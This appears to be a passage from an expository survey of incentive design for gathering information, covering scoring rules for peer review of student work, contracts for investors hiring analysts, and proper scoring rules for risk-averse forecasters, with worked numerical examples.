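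Li and colleagues point out that the teacher can make the V-shaped rule strictly proper by mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule. If 90% of the score comes from the V-shaped rule and 10% from the quadratic rule, the gain from reading in the example above falls only from 0.031 to 0.028. But a student who believes 0.85 and reports 0.99 loses only 0.002 on average, which may not be enough to make him think about the number. The teacher can increase this penalty by giving the quadratic rule more weight, but that further weakens the incentive to read.

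How much this matters depends on what the teacher wants the reports for. Li and colleagues care mainly about what a student learns from reading a classmate's work, and a rough verdict is enough to show that the student has probably read it. A teacher who wants to use the student's marks to grade the classmate needs more detail than "above" or "below".

When marks can take more than two values, a rule that uses only the expected mark can also fail to capture what the student has learned. A student might learn from reading an essay that it will get either a very high or a very low mark, while its expected mark stays at the class average. His report would then stay the same even though he knows more. Li and colleagues construct a case with four possible outcomes in which the best rule for the full set of probabilities gives a gain of at least 0.25, while the gain from any rule based on the expected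 mark is arbitrarily close to zero.

### Searching for a mistake over time

Reading a long proof takes time, and each page on which the student finds no mistake makes him more confident that the proof is sound. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) studies this kind of search. One of its examples is an analyst who looks for a warning sign in a company's accounts. In each period the agent can put in effort, which may turn up a piece of evidence. The principal sees neither the effort nor the evidence, and she wants the agent to keep searching for as long as possible.

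At any moment, a V-shaped rule with its tip at the agent's current belief gives him the strongest incentive to keep searching. As his belief changes during the search, the rule that was best at the start no longer gives the strongest incentive.

Suppose 80% of the proofs in a difficult assignment contain a mistake. If a proof contains one, each minute of reading has a 10% chance of revealing it. The student would give up 0.015 of the maximum score to avoid a minute of reading. The teacher gives him a score of 1 for correctly calling a proof sound, a smaller score b for correctly reporting a mistake, and 0 for a wrong verdict.

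With b = 0.25, a student who hasn't read the proof expects 0.2 from either verdict, so the tip equals his prior. He will search for up to 10 minutes. If he has found nothing by then, he puts the chance of a mistake at 58%, and another minute of searching isn't worth the effort. With b = 0.36, the tip moves to about 74% and he will search for up to 17 minutes, because the reward for finding a mistake is larger. The teacher can't raise b much further. With b = 1, the student would report a mistake without reading the proof and expect 0.8.

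In this example, finding a mistake settles the question. Li and Libgober prove that some V-shaped rule is then best, but its tip will generally not be at the prior. Their model assumes that the principal can't check the evidence. A teacher who asked students to point to the mistake could catch many who reported one without reading the work.

The best rule may not be V-shaped if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the student can find only one kind of evidence, such as a doubtful step that makes a mistake more likely without proving it. A single fixed rule is still enough, but it may need a third option that gives some credit whether or not the verdict is right. The student would choose this option when the evidence leaves him undecided, and knowing he will get some credit even then makes him more willing to start searching.

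If inconclusive evidence can point either way and the belief drifts slowly, even the best fixed rule may not get the most work out of the agent. In that case, the principal does better with rewards that depend on when the agent reports. The rewards for reporting without evidence have to fall over time, because an agent who expected them to rise could stop working and wait. In one of Li and Libgober's numerical examples, with ten periods, such a contract can keep the agent searching to the end as long as each period of search costs him no more than 0.049. The best fixed rule can do this only up to a cost of about 0.041.

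### Rubrics with many items

Teachers often mark a proof against a rubric, a list of items such as the base case, the induction step and the clarity of the writing. The obvious way to score a student's review is to apply a scoring rule to each item and average the results. The total can't exceed 1, so if there are ten items, each counts for only a tenth of the score. If the student learns something about only one or two items from reading the work, most of his score is the same as if he hadn't read it.

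Li and colleagues propose scoring the student only on the item where he expects to do best. He can pick that item himself after reading, or he can report on every item and let the teacher use his reports to choose which one to score. The two versions give the same incentives. He has no reason to lie in the second, because an honest report leads the teacher to the item he would have picked.

Suppose each of n items is equally likely to be right or wrong, and reading reveals the truth about each item with probability 1/n, independently of the others. The student's gain from reading is then as follows.

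| Number of items | Gain when the teacher averages all items | Gain when the student chooses one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.32 |

With any number of items, the student has at least a 63% chance of learning the truth about one of them, and he can then choose to have his whole score depend on it. Li and colleagues prove that the loss from scoring items separately can grow in proportion to the number of items. If the possible posteriors are symmetric around the prior, letting the student choose the scored item is the best rule. In all other cases, it achieves at least an eighth of the best possible gain, even when the items are correlated. To use this rule, the teacher needs to know only the average mark for each item.

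The student has to choose the item himself, because if the teacher picked one at random, each item would again count for 1/n of his expected score, which is no better than averaging. Checking only some submissions also weakens the incentive. If staff mark a random half, the gain from reading falls by half.

This rule gives the highest scores for spotting unusual mistakes. Suppose 95% of the class get the base case right and 60% write clearly. A student who is certain that the base case is wrong expects a score of 1. If he is certain that it is right, he expects only 0.53, whereas he expects 0.83 if he is certain that the writing is clear. If he suspects a mistake but sees a 30% chance that the item is right, he expects 0.84 on the base case and 0.75 on clarity.

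A score based on one item depends more on luck than an average does. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, suggest a compromise in which the teacher groups the items into topics, scores the student on his best item in each topic, and averages those scores.

### Many separate tasks

In this model of rubrics, the student decides once whether to read the submission, and reading may inform him about every item. If each item takes separate work, letting him choose one to report on may lead him to stop as soon as he has found something to report. Hartline and colleagues study this case, with tasks that each have a yes-or-no answer, both initially equally likely. Working on a task takes effort c and reveals the answer with probability p; otherwise the student learns nothing. The teacher wants him to do the most valuable set of tasks she can induce with a total score of at most 1.

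If the teacher could see whether a student had worked, a reward of c would be enough to make him do a task that costs him c. Because she can't, she needs a budget of at least 2c/p to make him work on a single task, where p is the probability that work reveals the answer. She gives him 2c/p for a right answer, c/p for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. If p is one half, the budget is four times what the task costs him.

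Adding up such rules can waste much of the budget. Suppose there are ten tasks. The student has an even chance of guessing each answer, and working on a task reveals its answer with probability 0.1. If each task counts for a tenth of the score, he will work only if a task costs him 0.005 or less. Now suppose the teacher instead asks him to name one task and answer it, and gives him 1 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. If he has to decide in advance how many tasks to work on, he will work on all ten as long as each costs him no more than about 0.019, nearly four times the limit under separate scoring.

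A simple threshold rule gives the full score to a student whose answers reach a set standard and nothing to other students. The standard may be one right answer or several. The drawback is that a student who takes the tasks one at a time can stop early. With a threshold of one, he stops as soon as he knows an answer, so on average he attempts at most 6.5 of the ten tasks.

The other rule that Hartline and colleagues propose adds up the separate scores and cuts off the total at 0 and 1. It works well when the student succeeds at many tasks, so that his total is fairly predictable. Very high or low totals are then rare, so the teacher can raise the stakes on each task without often cutting off the total.

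Finding the best set of tasks is computationally intractable in general, but simple methods can find a good one. With the cut-off sum, the teacher starts with the tasks that have the most value relative to the effort they require. With the threshold rule, she starts with the tasks that have the most value relative to their probability of success, because each likely success makes the student less dependent on the next task. Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of the two rules always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible value, even if the student chooses his tasks one at a time. Their main proofs assume that work on a task reveals either the whole answer or nothing.

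### Evidence from real classes

Written comments are usually more useful to a classmate than numbers, but they are harder to score. Wu and Hartline use a language model to turn them into reports that a V-shaped rule can score. The model first lists the main points in the staff's reviews of an assignment, such as whether the induction hypothesis is correct. The prior for each point is the share of staff reviews that are positive on it. The model then records whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or leaves it out, and an omission counts as "I don't know". The rule scores these answers against the staff's review of the same submission.

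Wu and Hartline prove that under this system, a student who hasn't looked at the submission can't expect a higher score from writing a review than from answering "I don't know". This holds even if the language model makes mistakes or he writes his review to mislead it, because his text can't depend on a submission he hasn't seen. A student can still gain something from observations that take little effort, such as a remark about the length of the proof. Two of their rules are meant to prevent this by scoring only the two topics with the most points to comment on.

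Wu and Hartline tested the rules on 628 reviews by 59 students in three classes, two in algorithms and one in mechanism design. When they ranked the students by average review score, the scores for written reviews matched the teacher's ranking better than conventional scores for numerical reviews did. They also matched the students' overall course grades better than the teacher's scores for the reviews did. The results suggest that the rules can identify good reviewers, but they don't show whether students would work harder under the rules, because Wu and Hartline calculated all the scores after the students had written their reviews.

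*ElicitationGPT* shows that students could manipulate their scores if a teacher simply asked a language model how good each review is. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) warns that neither a teacher's own scores nor a language model's are proper, so both may encourage guessing or irrelevant statements. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.55 in its peer-grading data, so each accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the other. The paper's solution is to fit a proper scoring rule as closely as possible to one of these sets of scores.

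Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath (2018), in *Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading*, tested an accuracy bonus on first-year students in an introductory computing course. Under their system, staff have also marked half the papers each student grades, and the student can't tell which. The teacher uses these papers to estimate how generous the student is and how much his marks vary. She then corrects his other marks for generosity and gives more weight to consistent graders. His bonus depends on how much closer his marks bring a classmate's final grade to the true one. The teacher learns the true grade only if the classmate asks for a regrade, and otherwise treats the final grade as correct.

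The students graded one set of papers under this system and another under the method common in large online courses, where the final grade is the median of the peer marks. Final grades were closer to the true ones under this system than under the median. Correcting and weighting the marks would improve the grades even if the students put in the same effort, so they may not have read more carefully.

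Online courses badly need such incentives. In one large course, students gave full credit about half the time to work in which an automatic check had found an error. *Improving Peer Evaluation Quality in Massive Open Online Courses* describes controlled experiments in Rice University's Python programming course on Coursera, where students graded one another's reviews as well as one another's programs. Simply knowing that others would examine their grading had a strong effect on its quality. A teacher may therefore get much of the benefit just by checking reviews, whichever formula she uses to score them.

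These methods depend on staff marking at least some of the work. Without staff marks, the teacher can only compare students' marks with one another, and students who all give the usual mark without reading the work will agree perfectly. Chakraborty and colleagues note that students are more likely to do this when reading takes a lot of effort. *Economic behavior of information acquisition* models students who choose how much to learn about an assignment when its true quality remains unknown, and identifies conditions under which peer grading fails.

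## An investor who hires an analyst

The teacher in the previous section had a fixed number of marks to give and wanted her students to read. An investor pays her analyst out of the money his advice earns, so she has to decide how much research is worth paying for. She also acts on his report, and her action can affect what she later learns about his work.

Economists call this problem delegated expertise. *Executive Effort and Selection of Risky Projects* (Lambert 1986) studied an executive who must work to learn how profitable the available projects are and then choose the best one. In Rasmusen's (1992) description of the model, the executive is risk-averse, and the principal sees only the cash that comes in afterwards, not the executive's effort or report. *Delegated Expertise* (Demski and Sappington 1987) took up the same problem. According to *Contracts for acquiring information* (Clark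 and Reggiani 2021), its basic point is that when nobody can observe the planning, moral hazard arises in the decision too, even if carrying out the decision costs nothing.

Suppose a share will return 100 if its price rises and 0 if it falls, with equal probability, while a bond will certainly return 50. The analyst can choose between them without effort, and a fixed fee, like a constant score, gives him no reason to study the share. To make him study it, the investor has to tie his pay to results, but then he will choose whatever pays him best. If she offers a bonus for any return above 50, he will pick the share without studying it. If she offers the bonus for any return of at least 50, he will pick the bond and collect every time. Lambert gives conditions under which such conflicts lead to too little investment in risky projects, and others under which they lead to too much.

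Both bonuses depend only on the investor's return. She can do better if the contract also depends on the analyst's recommendation and on what happened to the share price, because she can then reward him for being right.

### A contract from start to finish

This example adapts one of Clark and Reggiani's. The analyst can study the share as much as he likes, at a cost of 100 times the variance of his posterior. He cares only about his average pay and has no other work.

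The investor first works out how much study is worth paying for. Suppose the analyst initially puts the chance of a rise at 1/2, and study will move his estimate to either 1/2 + d or 1/2 − d, with equal probability. The investor will buy the share after good news, for an average return of 100(1/2 + d), and the bond after bad news. Her overall average return is 50 + 50d. The study costs the analyst 100d², so the surplus, 50d − 100d², is largest when d = 1/4. At that point the recommendation is right 75% of the time, the average return is 62.50, and the study costs 6.25.

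Next she sets the reward for being right. If he earns b more for a right call than for a wrong one, studying adds bd to his expected pay and costs 100d², so he chooses d = b/200. She wants d = 1/4, so b must be 50, which is also the difference between her own returns from a right decision and a wrong one.

Finally, she sets the level of pay. He expects 0.75 × 50 = 37.50 on top of whatever he gets for a wrong call. So that his expected pay just covers his costs of 6.25, she charges him 31.25 for a wrong call and pays him 18.75 for a right one. She keeps 56.25 on average, the same as if she had watched him study and reimbursed him.

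Selling the analyst the whole investment for a fixed 56.25, much as McCarthy proposed for the weatherman, does not have the same effect as the contract above if he can quit after studying. After bad news, his best choice is to buy the bond, which returns 50. He would lose 6.25, so he quits. Because he knows beforehand that he can quit, he also studies differently. The contract above avoids this problem because it amounts to selling him the investment for 81.25 if the price rises and 31.25 if it falls. At these prices, he expects to make 6.25 from reporting either good or bad news.

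### What the investor can get the analyst to learn

Whitmeyer and Zhang's *Buying Opinions* (2022) proves a general version of this result for any finite number of states (possible truths, such as "the price rises"). It assumes that the analyst can choose any set of posteriors that averages to his prior, that his costs are posterior-separable (the form that Tsakas needed for robust scoring rules), and that the contract can depend on the true state. The investor can then get him to learn in any pattern that stops short of certainty and to report what he learns honestly. In ordinary models of hidden effort, by contrast, some levels of effort may be impossible to induce.

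The learning the investor wants determines how much pay must differ between reports in each state, just as it determined the difference of 50 in the example. She can then choose only the overall level of pay in each state. If the analyst is risk-neutral and she can fine him, she can always set these levels so that she pays no more than if she could observe his learning, even if he can quit after studying.

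Limited liability changes the result because the investor can't fine the analyst. In the example, she must pay him at least 0 for a wrong call and 50 for a right one, or 37.50 on average. That leaves her with 25, half of what she would get by buying the bond without advice. Asking for less study doesn't help, because the reward for being right must be 200d. His expected pay is then 100d + 200d², but his advice adds only 50d to her return.

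Whitmeyer and Zhang show that limited liability costs the investor nothing extra if the analyst's other opportunities are good enough relative to the cost of study, because she would have to match them anyway. The threshold in this example is 31.25. It is lower when she asks for less: if he could earn 10 elsewhere, she could buy recommendations that are right up to about 59% of the time without overpaying. (At these prices she would still do better without him.)

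If the analyst is risk-averse, the investor has to pay more to get him to learn anything, because his pay must vary with the truth and he wants compensation for that risk. If he can also quit after studying, the investor may choose to pay him more on average than he needs, because doing so lets her offer him a less risky contract.

Whitmeyer and Zhang concede that contracts often can't depend on the truth. A baseball scout's bonus depends on whether the player he recommended makes the team, and a headhunter's fee on whether the firm hires the candidate. In their example of such a contract, the payment depends on the principal's action. She can no longer induce every pattern of learning, the agent may earn more rent, and she may no longer make the best decision for herself because her decision now determines what she owes.

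### Paying a share of the proceeds

Fund managers and company executives often receive a share of the profits. Clark and Reggiani show how far an optimal contract departs from this simple arrangement. Both parties in their model are risk-neutral, payments must lie between zero and the investor's return, and the analyst's capacity for study is limited. Any contract that can't be improved for one party without hurting the other then takes the form

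payment = α × return − β(state) − γ(decision, state).

Here α is the analyst's share, β is a transfer that depends only on the state, and γ is the "optimal distortion."

Suppose study costs the analyst only 25 times the variance of his posterior, but he only has time to reach 75% accuracy, as in the earlier example. Then a quarter of the return is just enough to make him use all his time. If he had more time, the investor would have to offer a larger share to make him use the extra time.

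A quarter share pays the analyst 12.50 when he recommends the bond. When he recommends the share, it pays 25 if the price rises and 0 if it falls. Some of this pay gives him no incentive to study, because he receives at least 12.50 when the price rises, whichever asset he recommended, and he has no influence over the price. The investor can therefore deduct 12.50 in that case.

| | Price rises | Price falls |
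|---|---|---|
| Quarter share, recommends the share | 25 | 0 |
| Quarter share, recommends the bond | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| After the transfer, recommends the share | 12.50 | 0 |
| After the transfer, recommends the bond | 0 | 12.50 |

With the plain quarter share, she pays the analyst 15.63 on average and keeps 46.88, so she would do better to buy the bond without him. With the transfer, she pays him 9.38 and keeps 53.13. He has the same incentive to study either way. If she cut his share below a quarter, he would study less and she would end up with less than 53.13.

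In this example, γ is zero. It matters when the investor wants to pay less than the share and the transfer allow. Suppose she wants to punish the analyst more for recommending the share before a fall, but she already pays him nothing in that case. She can adjust other payments, such as the one for recommending the share before a rise, because they also affect what he studies. The size of each adjustment depends on how learning about one state changes the cost of learning about another. γ depends on the recommendation alone if and only if the cost is proportional to mutual information. The analyst loses money on recommendations that tend to leave him at the zero limit and gains on those that tend to use up the investor's whole return.

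### Contracts for an investor who knows little

To calculate these payments, the investor must know what kinds of study the analyst could do and what each would cost him. Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* considers a principal who knows only some of the agent's options and judges each contract by the lowest average profit it could give her.

Suppose the investor knows that the analyst can produce an average return of 90 at a cost to himself of 10. If she pays him a third of the return, he can make 30 − 10 = 20. He may have other options she hasn't thought of, but he will use one only if it leaves him with at least 20. His third of the return must then be at least 20, so her two thirds must be at least 40. Carroll reports that a fixed share of the return always achieves the best possible guarantee of this kind. A bonus tied to particular results gives no such protection, because the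 analyst may know a way to reach those results that costs him little but also earns her little.

A variation on this contract gives the best guarantee when the analyst has to gather information. The analyst names the best decision overall and the best one within a restricted set. The investor follows the first recommendation but pays the analyst a share of what the second would have earned, with an adjustment that depends on the state.

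The restriction allows larger deductions. Suppose the investor in the earlier example could also bet against the share, for a return of 0 if the price rises. A quarter of that return would be 0, so deducting 12.50 when the price rises would make the analyst's pay for that bet negative. If she calculates his pay as though only the share and the bond were available, she can make the deduction again, and she can still bet against the share when he advises it.

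### Letting the analyst bet against his own advice

In the contracts with the share and the bond, the analyst recommends what to buy, and that recommendation also determines how the analyst's pay depends on the outcome. Zermeño Vallés (2012), in *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem*, asks what the two parties gain by separating these two roles. Under a menu contract, the analyst studies first and then picks from a list of options, each specifying a decision and a payment scheme. Zermeño Vallés assumes two states, risk-neutral parties, limited liability, and a contract that binds the investor to the chosen decision.

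Suppose the investment is larger. The share returns 1,000 or 0 with equal probability, and the bond returns 380. A study that costs the analyst 4 will move his estimate of the chance of a rise to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9, all equally likely. The investor should buy the bond if the analyst's estimate is 0.2 and the share if it is 0.4 or 0.9.

The cheapest way to make him study is an even bet on the direction of the price, which is the V-shaped rule with its tip at his prior. She pays him 15 if he is right and nothing if he is wrong, or 11.50 on average. But at an estimate of 0.4 he will bet on a fall, while she should buy the share. A menu with three options solves this:

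- buy the bond, and pay the analyst 15 if the share price falls;
- buy the share, and pay him 15 if the price falls;
- buy the share, and pay him 15 if the price rises.

At 0.4 he picks the middle option, advising her to buy the share while he bets against it. He has no reason to mislead her, because his bet on a fall pays the same whichever asset she buys.

Without a menu, each recommendation comes with a single bet. To get him to recommend the share at 0.4, she has to pay 36 for a correct recommendation of the share and only 24 for a correct recommendation of the bond. The uneven payments weaken his reason to study, so she has to pay more, 22 on average. She can instead keep the even bet and let him recommend the bond at 0.4. She loses a little on that decision but saves more on his pay.

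If the investor turns down a private start-up, she may never learn whether it would have succeeded. The analyst's pay for advising her to buy the bond must then be the same whether the start-up would have succeeded or failed. The table shows what she keeps on average in each case, with the same returns and probabilities. If she hired nobody, she would keep 500.

| Contract | Her decision at 0.4 | Keeps, listed share | Keeps, start-up |
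|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | Buys the risky asset | 548.5 | 541.0 |
| Single scheme | Buys the risky asset | 538.0 | 526.0 |
| Single scheme | Buys the bond | 541.8 | 534.3 |

Zermeño Vallés proves that with menus, the parties never need to distort a decision if every decision reveals the state. If some decisions don't reveal it, the parties may gain by choosing the revealing ones more often than the evidence justifies. Without menus, they usually gain from some distortion, which can favor either kind of decision. In the start-up example with a single scheme, the investor does better to choose the bond at 0.4, even though she then never finds out whether the analyst was right.

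A menu doesn't always do better than a single scheme. Suppose the investor would turn the start-up down without advice. The best menu may then have just two options: to turn it down and pay the analyst a fixed wage, or to invest and pay him only if it succeeds. Each option goes with a different decision, so a single scheme does just as well. Under this contract she invests in slightly too many start-ups. She loses very little by choosing the wrong decision when the two are almost equally good, and investing more readily lets her offer the analyst a bet closer to his prior. That gives him more reason to study.

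The investor and the analyst would generally gain if the contract could leave some decisions to chance, for instance by occasionally funding a rejected start-up to see what happens. Zermeño Vallés warns that such contracts are hard to carry out unless they bind both sides. If the analyst has more of his own money to put at risk, that can also lead to more study and better decisions. This may be why private equity funds require their partners to invest in them.

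### Recommendations to invest or pass

In *Three Tiers and Thresholds*, Keppo and Li (2025) apply these ideas to venture capital and private equity firms, where junior staff investigate companies and senior partners decide whether to invest. The junior chooses how accurate his investigation will be, at a cost that rises ever faster with accuracy, and then recommends investing or passing. Keppo and Li assume that the partner later sees the company's return even if she passed, perhaps because a competitor funded it. They show that she loses very little profit without this assumption.

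The investor provably needs to make at most two positive payments. Her payments must give the analyst enough reason to investigate and stop him from skipping the work and always making the same recommendation. Finding the cheapest payments that meet both requirements is a linear program with so few constraints that all but two payments can be zero. Usually one payment rewards a recommendation to invest that turned out well, and the other rewards a recommendation to pass that proved wise. If she paid only for successful investments, he might recommend investing whatever he found.

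The contract is simpler still if good and bad companies are equally common, their returns are mirror images, and higher returns are always stronger evidence of a good company. The partner then pays a single bonus if the junior recommended investing and the return is very high, or recommended passing and the return is very low.

In their numerical example, a good company returns 0, 1 or 2 times the investment with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and a bad company does so with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A return of 1 is equally likely for both, so a bonus paid at that return would cost money without rewarding accuracy. A return of 2 is three times as likely for a good company, and a return of 0 is three times as likely for a bad one.

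| Contract | Accuracy | Average return | Average pay | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One twelfth of the return | 75% | 1.10 | 0.092 | 1.008 |
| Bonus of 1/6 for a match at 0 or 2 | 100% | 1.20 | 0.100 | 1.100 |

Keppo and Li describe this as a gain of roughly 9%. But the partner could keep 1 without hiring anyone, so the junior is worth about 0.008 to her under the plain share and 0.1 under the bonus, about twelve times as much. They also prove that the best contract never leaves her with more than twice what the best plain share does. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because their proof sets the share to zero and so compares the best contract with paying for no investigation at all.

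Extreme returns are not always the most informative. In another of their examples, very high and very low returns are each as likely for a good company as for a bad one, and only moderately high and moderately low returns distinguish the two. The bonus should then depend on the moderate returns, because a bonus with a high hurdle would reward luck.

The decision is harder when the investor also chooses how much to invest. In *Contracting for Research* (Häfner and Taylor, 2018), a larger investment makes any project more likely to succeed. An analyst who is rewarded when a project he recommended succeeds is therefore tempted to exaggerate the strength of his evidence so that the investor will invest more. An analyst with negative findings is rewarded if the project fails, so he is tempted to get the investor to invest less.

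The principal can remove these temptations by adding fixed payments for modest findings, but this gets expensive. Häfner and Taylor show that she does better to commit to treating all findings above a certain strength alike, deliberately ignoring some of the information she paid for. She then invests slightly too little after the strongest findings, which loses her almost nothing, but she can reduce the fixed payments for all weaker findings.

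### When the contract can't depend on the truth

A firm that asks a consultant whether a new product will be profitable in the long run may have to wait years for the answer. It can pay him sooner by comparing his report with early sales or customer surveys. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) studies contracts that depend on such noisy signals of the state. Xia assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, can't be fined, and can learn about the signal only by learning about the state.

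With two states, the principal can pay based on the signal and induce any learning she could induce by paying based on the true state, as long as some value of the signal is at least slightly more likely in one state than in the other. With more states, she needs a signal that would let her work out the probability of every state if she observed it infinitely many times. A noisier signal makes learning more expensive to induce, but it doesn't restrict what the agent can be made to learn.

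Suppose the investor can't tie the analyst's bonus to the share price, only to an early indicator that is right 70% of the time in either state. To give him the same reason to study, she must raise the bonus from 12.50 to 31.25 and pay it whenever his recommendation matches the indicator. It will match 60% of the time, so he costs her 18.75 on average instead of 9.38. His advice adds only 12.50 to her return, so she should no longer hire him.

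The best indicator to base an expert's pay on may not be the best one for making a decision. Xia compares the 70% indicator with another that reads "low" half the time in the bad state and a fifth of the time in the good state. Someone who would act only if the chance of the good state fell below 0.29 would prefer the second indicator, because a "low" reading from it reduces that chance from 0.5 to 0.286, while a "low" reading from the first reduces it only to 0.3. But basing an expert's pay on the first indicator always costs less. With the second, the analyst in the example would cost about 22.

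Sometimes the principal never receives a usable signal of the truth to check reports against. For example, a journal editor can't look up a paper's true quality after the referees have reported. *Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021) considers a principal who hires several risk-neutral experts and can only compare their reports. There are two states, and each expert privately chooses how accurate his information will be. The cheapest contract that induces a given set of efforts pays the experts only when all their reports agree.

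Suppose two experts can each study at a cost of 1 and be right 75% of the time, or guess and be right half the time. If the principal could see the truth, a bonus of 4 for a correct report would be just enough to make an expert study. If she can only compare reports, she has to pay the bonus when they match. Two experts who study agree 62.5% of the time, while one who guesses agrees with the other half the time, so the bonus must be 8. She then pays each expert 5 on average instead of 3.

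The experts can also collect 8 every time if both always say "rise" without studying. Azrieli acknowledges this weakness, but argues that experts who can't talk to each other may find it hard to settle on the same answer, especially if neither answer is more obvious. The truth then gives them something to coordinate on. This argument is weaker when one answer is much more common, as with the students who all give the usual mark.

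Organisations already use such schemes. In a 2013 pilot at the US National Science Foundation, grant applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and each applicant's proposal rose or fell in the ranking depending on how well the applicant's reviews matched the overall ranking. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, employers can give the same task to several workers and pay only those whose answers match.

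Azrieli also finds that the principal should usually treat identical experts differently. If both states are equally likely, two experts who are each right 75% of the time let her make the right decision 75% of the time, because she has to guess when they disagree. If one is right 87.5% of the time and the other 62.5%, their average accuracy is the same, but she can follow the better one and be right 87.5% of the time. If she spreads the work over three experts who are each right two thirds of the time, she is right 74% of the time. She therefore often does best to ask one expert for more work and pay him more, even though study gets more expensive the further he takes it.

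Comparing reports can help even when the investor sees the outcome. In a model by Gromb and Martimort, which Häfner and Taylor summarise, the principal wants two pieces of evidence about a project. She pays less if she hires two experts to find one piece each than if she hires one to find both, because she can reward agreement between them as well as accuracy. The advantage depends on the experts not colluding.

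## An expert who dislikes risk and cannot be fined

If an expert does too little work, the principal can raise the stakes of his contract. In most of the cases so far, the expert cared only about his average pay, so higher stakes always made him work harder. How much higher stakes cost the principal depends on whether she can fine him for being wrong and on how much he dislikes risk.

### The price of ruling out fines

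Suppose again that rain and dry weather are equally likely on the day of the concert. The satellite images indicate the right weather 75% of the time, and studying them costs the forecaster c. The organiser asks him to predict the weather and pays him depending on whether he is right.

If she can fine him, she can pay him 2c for a right answer and charge him 2c for a wrong one. A forecaster who guesses then breaks even on average, while one who studies the images earns an average of 0.75 × 2c − 0.25 × 2c = c, which just covers the cost of his work.

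If she can't fine him, she can only offer a bonus for a right answer. Studying raises his chance of winning it from 50% to 75%, which is worth a quarter of the bonus to him, so the bonus must be 4c. He then earns 3c on average, of which 2c is rent, the same amount he would average by guessing.

The rent grows as the signal gets weaker. If the signal is right with probability a, the bonus must be c/(a − ½) and the rent is c/(2a − 1).

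| Signal is right | Bonus without fines | Average pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2c | 2c | c |
| 75% | 4c | 3c | 2c |
| 60% | 10c | 6c | 5c |
| 55% | 20c | 11c | 10c |

In the concert example, the images are worth 50 to the organiser and the evening's work costs the forecaster 10. She pays him 30 on average, so she gains 20. If the work cost him more than 16.67, she would have to pay him more than 50 on average, so she would do without the images even though they would be worth far more than the work costs him.

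### How caution changes the report

To model risk aversion, Liu and Saona give the agent exponential utility, −e^(−θz) for a payment of z, where θ measures how strongly he dislikes risk. A gamble Z is then worth as much to him as a sure payment of

−(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θZ)],

which economists call its certainty equivalent. With this utility, a fixed cost of research lowers the value of every gamble by exactly that cost. The size of θ depends on the unit of money. At θ = 0.03, the value used below, an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth only 21.5 to him.

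Under the quadratic rule, 100[1 − (r − x)²], a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.75 expects an honest report to pay 81.25 on average, while a report of 0.5 pays a sure 75. At θ = 0.03, the honest report is worth only about 72.9 to him, so he prefers the sure payment. Any forecaster with this belief and θ above about 0.023 would also prefer the sure payment to the honest report.

His best report is in between, at about 0.61. It pays 84.7 if it rains and 62.9 if it doesn't, and is worth 77.8 to him. Liu and Saona cite a general result by Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller that risk-averse agents tend to move their reports towards even odds. An organiser who knew θ could work back from 0.61 to 0.75.

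Correcting his report would not fix his incentive to study. Without the images he reports 0.5 and gets 75 for certain, and with them he has a gamble worth 77.8 to him. The images are worth 2.8 to him, compared with 6.25 to a forecaster who doesn't mind risk. Doubling all the payments raises their value only to 3.5, because he moves his report closer to 0.5 when more money is at stake. Their value never exceeds 4.8 however large the payments are, so no multiple of the quadratic rule will get him to do an evening's work that costs him 10.

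### Rules for a known dislike of risk

If the principal knows θ, she can design payments that make honesty optimal again. The agent wants e^(−θs), where s is his payment, to be as small as possible on average. Liu and Saona use this to adapt the tangent construction for ordinary proper rules. The principal draws a concave curve H that stays above zero, takes its tangent at the reported probability r, and pays

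s(r, 1) = −(1/θ) ln[H(r) + (1 − r)H′(r)]

s(r, 0) = −(1/θ) ln[H(r) − rH′(r)].

A tangent to a concave curve never falls below the curve, so the honest report gives the agent the lowest average of e^(−θs). Liu and Saona prove that every rule proper for this agent has this form.

A simple way to build such a rule is to take an ordinary proper score h between 0 and 1 and a maximum payment M, and pay −(1/θ) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−θM))h]. With the quadratic rule, M = 100 and θ = 0.03, a report of 0.75 earns 73.8 if the event happens and 17.9 if it doesn't, while a report of 0.5 earns 41.6 either way. The sure payment is now low enough that the forecaster prefers to report honestly.

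The table compares this corrected rule with the quadratic rule and with a simple bet that pays 100 for naming the right weather. All figures are for the forecaster with θ = 0.03.

| Rule | Worth to him without the images | Worth to him with them | Gain | Average payment if he studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 75.0 | 77.8 | 2.8 | 79.3 |
| Corrected quadratic | 41.6 | 49.3 | 7.7 | 59.8 |
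| Bet of 100 | 21.5 | 41.6 | 20.1 | 75.0 |

When both outcomes are equally likely, the bet gives the largest gain of any rule with payments between 0 and 100, whatever θ is. For other priors, Liu and Saona find that under the best rule the agent still reports only which side of the prior their belief falls on, but the payments depend on θ. If the prior chance of rain is 20% and θ = 0.03, the payments are as follows.

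| Report | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| "Above 20%" | 100 | 41.6 |
| "Below 20%" | 0 | 100 |

As the forecaster's risk aversion falls, the payment of 41.6 rises, reaching 64.3 at θ = 0.01 and approaching 75 as θ approaches zero. The limiting rule is one of the best rules for a risk-neutral forecaster. It differs from the V-shaped rule for peer graders, which would pay 100 or 0 for "above" and 0 or 25 for "below", only by adding 75 on every dry day. The forecaster gets this extra amount whatever they say, so a risk-neutral forecaster has the same reason to study under both rules.

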